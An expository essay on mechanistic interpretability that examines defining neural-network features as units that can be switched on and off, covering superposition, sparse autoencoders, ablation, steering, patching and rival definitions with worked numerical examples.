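# Features in neural networks as units that can be switched on and off: how the definition is used and where it is insufficient

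## Neurons, activations and the tools used to find features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. Its developers choose the procedure but not the steps that the trained network carries out between input and output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. Its basic unit is the "feature", which is roughly a part of the network's internal state that corresponds to some recognisable piece of information, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or the fact that a text is in Korean.

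There are several competing definitions of a feature. One working definition is anything in the network that is active on some inputs and inactive on others, and that an experimenter can switch on or off. This on/off definition is quick to apply because it only requires a unit to have two states. However, it ignores how strongly a unit is active, and it includes units that have no meaning or no effect on the network's output. How much these limitations matter depends on what the units are and how researchers read and change them.

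### Neurons and directions

Networks compute in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list, the layer's activations. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number standing there on a given input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a layer of three neurons. The previous layer has produced (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first neuron multiplies these by its own three weights and adds up the results:

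$$(0.34 \times 0.2) + (-0.02 \times 0.4) + (1.01 \times 0.6) \approx 0.67$$

The other two neurons do the same calculation with different weights and get 1.57 and −3.02. Finally, the ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the layer's state on this input is (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), with the first two neurons active and the third inactive.

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Take the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the same layer. The activation of this direction is the projection of the layer's state onto it, which means multiplying position by position and adding:

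$$(0.6 \times 0.67) + (0.8 \times 1.57) + (0 \times 0.00) \approx 1.66$$

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the direction has length 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Even a layer this small has infinitely many directions, and most of them presumably correspond to nothing of interest. A "unit" is any part of a network whose activation an experimenter can read and set, whether a neuron or a direction.

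In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the case for studying single neurons depends on the part of the network. Every transformer layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that applies a function like ReLU to each number in a list of activations separately, which gives the individual positions in that list a special status. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such step. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would produce a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every position, so researchers look for directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore usually reserves the word "neuron" for places like the inside of an MLP.

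### Polysemanticity and superposition

Interpreting a unit means tying it to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a separate piece of information or knowledge that can recur, in recognisable form, in many different examples and settings. Examples are "a dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise". A piece of information that a network reuses consistently would also qualify, even if people have no word for it. It may take context to tell which concept is present. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but the concept "financial institution" is the same piece of information in every sentence where it appears.

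Some neurons respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues describe how a single-concept neuron for "blue" would behave. Its activation would be large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing the activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of polysemantic neurons, including one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A high activation in such a neuron does not show which of these concepts is present, and an experimenter who switches the neuron off may disturb all of them at once.

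The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

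In the pentagon, five arrows of length 1 point out from the centre, 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, the projection onto arrow 1 is 1. The projection is also 0.31 onto each of its two neighbours and −0.81 onto each of the two far arrows, although those features are absent. This error is called interference. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, with arrow 2 between them, the projections are 0.19 each for features 1 and 3 and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. So the scheme only works if features are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together. Larger layers have much more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

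Superposition is well established in toy networks, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise without superposition. When Bricken and colleagues eliminated superposition from a model by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain this, they consider a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next word perfectly after A and has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two features.

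### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along unknown, overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled up a version with a simple definition.

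Let $x$ be the layer's state, a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $n$ rows, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The result is $n$ scores, one for each entry in the dictionary. The TopK rule then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

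The decoder turns the few surviving numbers back into an approximation of the original state:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Common values of $k$ range from 32 to 150.

A latent is one entry of the dictionary. Latent $i$ has an activation $z_i$, which is zero on most inputs, and a direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder therefore computes $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where the sum has at most $k$ nonzero terms. As with any other unit, an experimenter can read $z_i$, or change it and pass the altered $\hat{x}$ on to the rest of the network.

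The pentagon shows both why this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose an SAE has $k = 1$ and five latents whose directions are the five arrows. When only feature 1 is present, the scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. TopK keeps only the 1, which removes the interference, and the decoder returns the original state exactly. When features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to 0.62 times arrow 2, so latent 2 gets the top score. The decoder again returns the state exactly, so the training error is zero even though feature 2 is absent. In real models, researchers have no list of true features to check the latents against, and such a list may not exist. Barez and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability and recommend regarding an SAE's latents as one workable decomposition among several.

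Earlier SAEs, including the one Bricken and colleagues used, had no TopK rule. They applied ReLU to the scores, and their training error included a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty sets some activations to zero, but it also shrinks the remaining ones, so a latent can look weaker than it should.

Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. About 7% of those latents were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Without special precautions, the share of dead latents could reach 90%. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions also worsened its predictions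 to the level of a model with roughly a tenth of its training compute.

The training objective does not specify any concepts. Each latent is a number and a direction, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs on which it is active and propose a meaning. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) explain in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that a transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but learns to predict a component's output from that component's input.

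Neurons remain a plausible alternative to SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons were enough, so neurons did as well as SAE latents on that task. Previous comparisons had mostly used the MLP's outputs, whose individual coordinates have no special status. Using the activations inside the MLP made the required set about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each unit's importance closed the remaining gap. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Tigges and colleagues that short descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, predicted when those neurons would be strongly active.

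### Reading an activation and setting it

Experiments on units come in two kinds. In the first, a reading experiment, researchers run the network on many inputs, record a unit's activation for each, and compare the activations with something known about the inputs. Feucht and Bau describe a reading experiment on an image classifier. The researchers marked where in each picture a unit was in the top 1% of its range, had a separate program label the objects in the picture, and measured how much the marked areas and labelled objects overlapped. They found units for aeroplanes, heads and fur. A reading experiment does not change the network, so it cannot show whether the network uses the activation.

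In a setting experiment, the researcher pauses the computation at some layer, overwrites a unit's activation and then runs the rest of the network.

Ablation is the plainest version. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a body of text or images. In the image classifier, zeroing a single unit that went with snow cut accuracy on the category "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the state's projection onto it. For the three-neuron layer this gives

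$$(0.67, 1.57, 0) - 1.66 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) \approx (-0.32, 0.24, 0)$$

and the first neuron now has a negative activation, which it could never have after a ReLU. Ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, and then it is hard to know whether the damage comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the state. Zeroing a neuron that is seldom near zero carries the same risk, and this is one reason to prefer the mean.

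Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation in order to push the output in a chosen direction. The usual recipe adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the state:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. With $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the example layer moves to (1.87, 3.17, 0) and the direction's activation rises from 1.66 to 3.66. The vector may come from an SAE, or from subtracting the average state on one set of inputs from the average state on a contrasting set. The effect of steering depends on the rest of the input. In the church pictures, turning up the door units made the network draw extra doors, but not when the researchers turned them up in the sky. Steering one feature may also change others if their directions overlap. In the pentagon, adding 1 along one arrow also adds 0.31 to the reading on each of its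 two neighbours.

Activation patching takes the new value from a second run of the network. Suppose the question is which units carry the number of the subject in "The parents", a fragment from the test set that Arora and colleagues used. A natural yardstick $M$ is the score the model gives to "are" as the next word minus the score it gives to "is". The researcher first runs the model on "The parent" and records the activations $\tilde{h}_S$ of a set of units $S$. The next step is to run it on "The parents" (call this input $x$), put the recorded values in place of the originals, and let the computation finish. The effect of those units is

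$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's normal output and the second term comes from the patched run. A large value means that swapping these few numbers moved the model from "are" towards "is". The replacement values come from a real sentence, so each of them is at least a value that the unit takes in normal operation. Ablation fits the same formula with zeros or averages as the replacement. The two procedures can nevertheless answer different questions. Barez and colleagues use ablation to test whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, by checking whether the behaviour disappears without it. To test whether the unit is sufficient, they patch its activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

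## The on/off definition and its rivals

The on/off definition treats a feature as a unit whose activation researchers can both read and set. It is informal and has no standard published wording, so it needs to be spelled out before anyone can say what it includes.

Take a trained network and a set of inputs $D$. In a language model, an input $x$ is a text together with one position in it, because every unit has a separate activation at each token. The definition then needs:

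- a unit $u$;
- a readout $a_u(x)$, which is the activation of $u$ on input $x$;
- a threshold $t$, with $u$ "on" when $a_u(x) > t$ and "off" otherwise;
- an operation $do(a_u := v)$, which replaces the activation with the value $v$ and lets the rest of the network run.

The last piece of notation comes from causal inference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for any intervention that fixes a value, including zero ablation and activation patching. The unit $u$ is a feature if two conditions hold. There must be inputs $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ for which

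$$a_u(x) > t \ge a_u(x')$$

and an experimenter must be able to carry out $do(a_u := v)$ for values of $v$ on both sides of $t$.

*Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, describes a simple example of an on/off feature from 2015. Karpathy and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of a text. It is natural to call one of the network's neurons a switch, because it became highly active after an opening bracket and stopped being active at the matching closing bracket.

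Zero is a natural choice of threshold for a neuron after a ReLU or for an SAE latent, since both are exactly zero when inactive. A direction has no such inactive value. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) had an activation of 1.66 in the three-neuron layer, so it is on if $t = 1$ and off if $t = 2$, and the network provides no basis for choosing between them. Some experimenters set the threshold by rank, for instance at the top 1% of a unit's activations, but then the unit is on 1% of the time by construction. If $t$ is free, the first condition only requires that the activation varies, because a threshold can be placed between any two different values.

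Whether a unit meets the definition also depends on the choice of $D$. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The same is true of a claim that a unit switches on and off. For example, the dead latents in the GPT-4 dictionary fail the first condition on the sample used, but some might pass on a larger one.

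Finally, the setting operation needs a recipe when the unit is not a single neuron. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the usual recipe shifts the layer's state $h$ along that direction:

$$h' = h + \big(v - a_u(x)\big)\,d$$

Setting the example direction to 1 in this way gives the state (0.28, 1.04, 0). An experimenter could instead leave the second neuron at 1.57 and lower the first to −0.43. The direction's activation would again be 1, but the next layer would receive different numbers and might produce a different output.

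### Two readings of "can be switched"

The phrase "can be activated or deactivated" can mean that the network itself produces both states on ordinary inputs (the activity reading) or that an experimenter can produce them by overwriting the activation (the control reading). The formal version of the definition requires both, but informal usage often relies on only one.

A quantity can satisfy either reading without satisfying the other. A dead latent is never active on the sample, yet an experimenter can set it to 5, and the decoder will add 5 times its direction to the reconstruction. A neuron with the same positive activation on every input is never off, but an experimenter can zero it. The number of active neurons in a layer, by contrast, may be above 100 on some inputs and below 100 on others, so it has two states in the required sense. But many different layer states share the same count,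 so "set the count to 50" has no definite meaning until someone decides which neurons to change.

Joshi and colleagues note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have used the word "feature" for individual neurons, linear directions, entries of an SAE's dictionary and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that account for a particular behaviour). They write that all of these are "internal intervenable units of the model", which is the control reading.

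Taken literally, the control reading excludes almost nothing, because anyone with full access to a network can overwrite its activations. Being able to set a unit reflects the experimenter's access, not the unit's role in the computation. People who talk about switching a feature on presumably also mean that the output then changes in a relevant way, which is a causal claim and requires a causal test. The activity reading is also weak, because if the threshold can be set anywhere, any unit whose activation varies can be counted as switching on and off.

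### What the definition includes

Most neurons count as features under the on/off definition. For example, the third neuron in the three-neuron layer is off on the example input and would be on for any input that made its weighted sum positive. A polysemantic neuron also counts as a single feature, however many unrelated concepts it responds to.

SAE latents fit the definition best. TopK sets all but $k$ of them to zero, so a threshold of zero separates on from off. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with $k = 32$, the average latent would be active on one token in 500,000. However, this switching is partly a product of the method, because TopK is part of the SAE, not the network under study. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between an SAE's directions and human concepts as a further question.

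A randomly chosen direction also meets the on/off definition. If we project each state in a language model's residual stream onto a random vector of length 1, the result varies from token to token. With the threshold at the median, the direction is on for half of all tokens, and an experimenter can set the projection with the same formula as for any other direction. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with any given feature direction, so its activation combines small contributions from whichever features are present.

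Requiring a feature to distinguish between inputs does not help much. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls features "input-differentiating directions", but a random direction also differentiates inputs. The paper's description of "furriness" adds a more substantial condition that the on/off definition lacks: the model has learned to treat that direction as corresponding to a property relevant to its predictions.

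The last test case comes from Elhage and colleagues, who remark that "cat" and "car" are two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures of features. Suppose a layer represents the presence of a cat by a number $c$ and the presence of a car by a number $r$, each 0 or 1. Now define

$$m = c + r, \qquad n = c - r$$

With a threshold of 0.5, $m$ is on for images with a cat, a car or both, and $n$ is on for images with a cat and no car. Both are directions in the layer, and an experimenter can set either of them. They carry the same information as the original pair, because $c = (m + n)/2$ and $r = (m - n)/2$. So $m$ and $n$ meet the on/off definition as well as $c$ and $r$ do.

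Such mixtures are easy to find. In the pentagon, the direction halfway between arrows 1 and 2 has an activation of 0.81 when either feature 1 or feature 2 is present alone, and a negative activation when any of the other three is present alone. If feature 1 is "cat" and feature 2 is "car", this direction detects cats and cars, although the network was trained only on the five separate features. A mixture can also coincide with an actual neuron, as with the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1.

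### Eggs, cubes and the number of features

Since neurons, latents and random directions can all qualify, the definition does not determine how many features a layer has. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 features if the units are neurons, 4,096 if they are the latents of one particular SAE (minus any dead ones), and infinitely many if they are directions.

An old example about categories, with blue eggs and red cubes, suggests that the number of features would remain ambiguous even if we counted only the sensible candidates. A hypothetical model names the kind of object in an image as a red cube, a red egg, a blue cube or a blue egg. Researchers study it on twenty images. One of its layers has a colour coordinate, 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape coordinate, 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The next layer uses both coordinates to choose the words.

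The obvious description has two features, "red" and "cube", which lie along the two axes. Each kind of object also sits in its own corner of the plane, and a direction of length 1 points to each corner. The six directions have the following activations.

| Image | "red" | "cube" | "red cube" | "red egg" | "blue cube" | "blue egg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
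| Red egg, (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Blue cube, (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Blue egg, (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 0.5, each of these directions is on for some images and off for others. The states of the two property features determine the model's answer, and so do the states of the four object features, exactly one of which is on for each image.

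The layer can also be described with twenty features, one for each image studied. Real images differ in minor ways. For example, a furry surface makes "blue egg" slightly more likely, while a translucent one favours "blue cube". If the layer has further dimensions for these details, each image can have its own direction and a threshold that only that image exceeds. This description is a lookup table with twenty rows, which is uninteresting but correctly predicts the model's answer on every image studied.

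An SAE may not recover the two properties. With $k = 1$, it has to rebuild each state from a single latent. Four latents pointing to the corners can do this exactly. For example, 1.41 times the "red cube" direction is (1, 1). The two property directions cannot rebuild every state this way. A dictionary with twenty latents could also reproduce the minor details. So a wider dictionary may replace broad features with narrower ones without finding anything truer about the network.

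Something similar happens in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses "feature splitting", in which researchers find more or fewer features depending on how they set up the SAE, with no principled basis for preferring one result. Better SAEs would not necessarily fix this. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford University, points out that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined even when the reconstruction error is zero and the sparsity level is fixed.

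Williams and colleagues question whether a single correct decomposition exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without holding that only one of these levels is real, and the useful level depends on what they want to explain or control. This argument is persuasive for the twenty images. Grouping inputs into four cases is a reasonable way to test software, and if the twenty images were the only inputs that mattered, the lookup table would be a complete account.

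But the descriptions are not interchangeable on new inputs. The lookup table has no entry for a twenty-first image. For a purple egg at (0, −1), halfway between red and blue, "red" and "cube" are both off, the same pattern as for a blue egg. The object features "red egg" and "blue egg" both have an activation of 0.71, so both are on, a combination that never occurred among the twenty images. The model's output depends on the weights of the next layer. Anyone predicting behaviour outside the sample therefore has a reason to prefer one description, but that reason comes from the rest of the network, not from the units having two states.

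### Rival definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They were dissatisfied with it because it includes "cat plus car", whereas the properties that interested them seemed to be basic abstractions that form reliably across models. This definition is even looser than the on/off one, because a function of the input need not correspond to anything in the network that an experimenter could set.

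Another definition requires a feature to be a property humans can understand. This gives the definition content and rules out most random directions, but it also rules out properties a network might discover before people do. For example, if AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, relied on a chemical structure unknown to science, that structure should presumably count as a feature.

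While writing, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models. The definition is meant to exclude "cat plus car", since they hoped a bigger network would have separate neurons for cats and cars. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early. Another reason for caution is that Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in a model without superposition, which suggests that adding neurons may not be enough to give every property its own.

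Lewis Smith argues in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that if features are the intermediate quantities in a network's computation, a network might consist entirely of such features in superposition, yet many of them might correspond to nothing a human would recognise. A reader commenting on the post added that existing techniques probably cannot distinguish such a network from one that does not consist of these features at all.

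When asked to define features, researchers also tend to describe them as intermediate quantities, the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements. Chris Olah compares reverse engineering a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with a neuron or feature direction in place of a variable. But there may be no unique algorithm, and people can misidentify what even a tiny network computes. Researchers checked every input to a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and first concluded that its MLP multiplies sines and cosines. A later proposal was that the MLP computes these products as a difference of two squares, using $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4 = xy$. A further analysis found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. An on/off test of the MLP's neurons would have given the same result under all three accounts.

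In everyday research, "feature" usually means a salient property of the input that the model represents, where changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. This definition adds requirements about content and effect to the on/off conditions. Theoretical work often needs no definition because it takes the features as given. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, for example, the experimenters supplied the features as the input, so nobody had to ask whether they were the right ones.

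Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They build on work by Engels and colleagues, who call an input feature reducible if it separates into independent patterns that occur together, or if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. Either way, "cat plus car" is reducible. But many useful categories look reducible too. If every photograph shows one animal, a unit for "cat or dog" is a mixture of patterns that never occur together, although "pet" is a good concept. Irreducibility suits a search for the smallest parts, and Williams and colleagues cite this review as an example of the search for a network's true features.

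Joshi and colleagues instead define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation, such as a line or a plane through the origin. This definition doesn't even require a feature to have two states. Showing that a feature is meaningful then requires further empirical evidence. This separation helps avoid mistaking the discovery of a feature for the discovery of a meaning, which is easy to do when the word "feature" covers both.

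Barez and colleagues give the most demanding definition. A feature associated with a concept $c$ is a geometric structure in the activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" $c$. A structure is therefore a feature only in relation to some concept. A structure that researchers have identified and can manipulate is a candidate feature, and it may be one of many that a network uses for the same concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding this direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there, since other structures may also contribute. A unit that meets only the on/off definition is a candidate in a weaker sense, because it need not have a proposed concept yet.

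The survey is not quite consistent about which concepts features can represent. Its definition of a concept includes those without a natural human description, but it introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. The broader reading fits the formal definition better.

The definitions give different results for the difficult cases:

| Definition of a feature | Random direction | "Cat plus car" | Structure no human understands |
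|---|---|---|---|
| On/off unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-understandable property | Usually not | Arguably yes | No |
| Neuron in a sufficiently large network | Presumably not | Not if large networks separate the two | Yes |
| Irreducible unit | No | No | Yes |
| Subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive and causally relevant | Only if it passes both tests for some concept | Depends on what counts as a concept | Yes, on the broader reading |

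The bottom entry for "cat plus car" may be surprising, since the definition of Barez and colleagues is strict. The mixture is a poor predictor of cats because it is also on for cars. But it predicts "a cat or a car" perfectly, and raising it could well push the output towards cats and cars, in which case it would meet both requirements for that concept. The definition excludes the mixture only if "a cat or a car" is not a concept, and the survey's phrase "distinct, reusable unit of information" leaves room for argument about that. Tests of prediction and causation can connect a unit to a given concept, but they do not determine which concepts are worth testing.

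### Vehicle and content

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "feature" both for parts of the network and for things in its input, as the philosopher Iwan Williams explains in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). An influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues mostly treats features as parts of the network, for instance when it says that weights connect them, but elsewhere it treats them as things in the picture, such as the head of a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a feature is usually a property of the input, like the colour red, but sometimes it is a part of the network, like a curve detector.

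Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that does the representing, such as the firing rate of a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as a curve, a dog's head or positive sentiment. On a map, a printed line is the vehicle and the river it represents is the content. Williams points out that the two raise separate research questions. For a vision model, one can ask about content, such as whether the model represents dogs or only fluffy things, and about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons or with other directions, and in which layer.

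The unit, the readout, the threshold and the setting operation in the on/off definition all concern the vehicle, meaning the network and the equipment around it. If a unit is on for every photograph of a dog in a dataset and off for everything else, and dogs are the only fluffy things in the dataset, the unit could stand for "dog" or for "fluffy". The record of on and off states would be the same in both cases, and so would everything else the definition mentions.

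Strictly speaking, the on/off definition also includes units that are not vehicles. Williams and colleagues define a vehicle as something whose function is to encode content, and a random direction can meet the on/off definition without having that function. Units that meet the definition are better called "internal states". *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word "representation", applies this term to any measured state of a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation.

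The label "content" can also hide differences. Lee and colleagues use "feature" mainly in the content sense, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. They note that of two prominent studies of "gender", one tested whether a shift in activation space turns words like "king" into words like "queen", while the other examined gender bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence about the vehicle for one would not necessarily apply to the other.

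Philosophers have long asked what gives a vehicle its content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts Jerry Fodor's objection to the view that a state represents whatever causes it. A dog causes activity in the brain through a long chain that includes a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is unclear why the dog should be the content and not one of the other links. A popular response is that content depends partly on the state's function, meaning what the system is set up to do with it. If that is right, settling a unit's content requires knowing what later parts of the network do with its activity, as well as which inputs activate it.

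*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this idea for networks. It argues that, at least in some cases, an internal state's role as a variable in a simplified causal model of the computation captures its content well. For a content such as "the two shapes are the same", however, it finds no set of points in the state space that could serve as the vehicle, which complicates the view that vehicles are places in a network. The vehicle is better understood as an operation that puts the network into the state of representing that content. In such a case, the ability to intervene is part of what identifies the vehicle.

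An experimenter can still switch a vehicle on or off without establishing what content it carries. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting an activation pattern from the language model Qwen2 into another model, Phi-3. Compared with a negative control, the insertion reproducibly shifted Phi-3's output towards the region of representations associated with the original input. But when Phi-3 then generated text freely, its subject matter departed from the source's. The paper therefore claims only to have transferred the vehicle.

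## Where treating features as switches works

Some research only requires knowing whether a unit is on or off, not what it represents. Researchers can count active units, prove results about networks that compute logic, list units to study further, and compare a network's output when a unit is on with its output when the unit is off.

### Counting active latents

The L0 of an SAE is the mean number of latents active per token. In a TopK SAE, the experimenter sets this number by choosing $k$. The SAEs used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have no such limit, so their training included a penalty on L0 to keep it low. L0 indicates how many latents someone would have to look at to account for one token. An active latent adds one to the count whether its activation is 0.1 or 50.

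L0 also limits how many on/off patterns a dictionary can produce. If exactly 3 of 1,000 latents are active, the number of possible patterns is

$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

The base-2 logarithm of this number is 27.3, so the pattern carries at most about 27 bits of information. A thousand switches that could be set in any combination would carry 1,000 bits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives $k \log_2(d/k)$ as a rough estimate for $d$ features with $k$ active, which comes to 25 bits here. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the exact count gives roughly 650 bits per token. These are upper limits, because some latents are active much more often than others and many tend to occur together. Recording how strongly each latent is active would take more bits.

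A latent's firing rate is the share of inputs on which its activation is above zero. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) computes this separately for each language:

$$p_{i,\ell} = \Pr\big(z_i(t) > 0\big), \quad t \text{ a text segment in language } \ell$$

A latent that fires on 90% of Korean segments and 1% of all others would be a good candidate for a language-specific latent. The paper looks for such latents to remove information about language from a system that searches texts in several languages. Two states are enough for this purpose because a segment is normally either in Korean or not.

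Dead latents have a firing rate of zero, so they take up space in the dictionary without contributing anything. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) counted them in SAEs trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search. With the Gemini embedding model and a dictionary of 9,216 latents, 29% were dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$. With the smaller dictionary for the BGE model, the share was about 5% at $k = 64$ and 1% at the higher values of $k$. The TopK rule keeps more latents when $k$ is larger, so it makes sense that fewer are dead.

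Researchers can revive dead latents during training with two methods that only require knowing which latents are at zero. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE represented badly. *Explanations that Transfer* added a second training objective that makes the dead latents reconstruct what the others miss. At $k = 64$, this cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38.

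Training directly on the firing rate is harder, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every on/off state unchanged, so the rate doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. *LANGSAE EDITING* avoids this problem by replacing the sharp step between off and on with a smooth curve, and then penalises latents whose estimated rate is below a target.

### Scoring latents against known features

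Firing rates show how often a latent is on, but not whether it is on at the right times. Checking that requires a list of true features, which nobody has for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from predefined features.

The standard dataset has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space and its own probability of firing. For each sample, a random draw determines which features are on, usually about 34. Some features tend to occur together, and some can only be on if a broader feature is on, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Each feature that is on gets a random strength. The sample, which is all the SAE receives, is the sum of these features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

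After training an SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with the feature whose direction is closest to its own. They then treat the latent as a yes/no classifier, which answers "yes" whenever its activation is above zero. Precision is the share of the latent's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. The F1 score combines the two:

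$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is on in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 120 samples, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and F1 is about 0.82. Accuracy would be a poor measure for features this rare, since a latent that never fired would have 99% accuracy.

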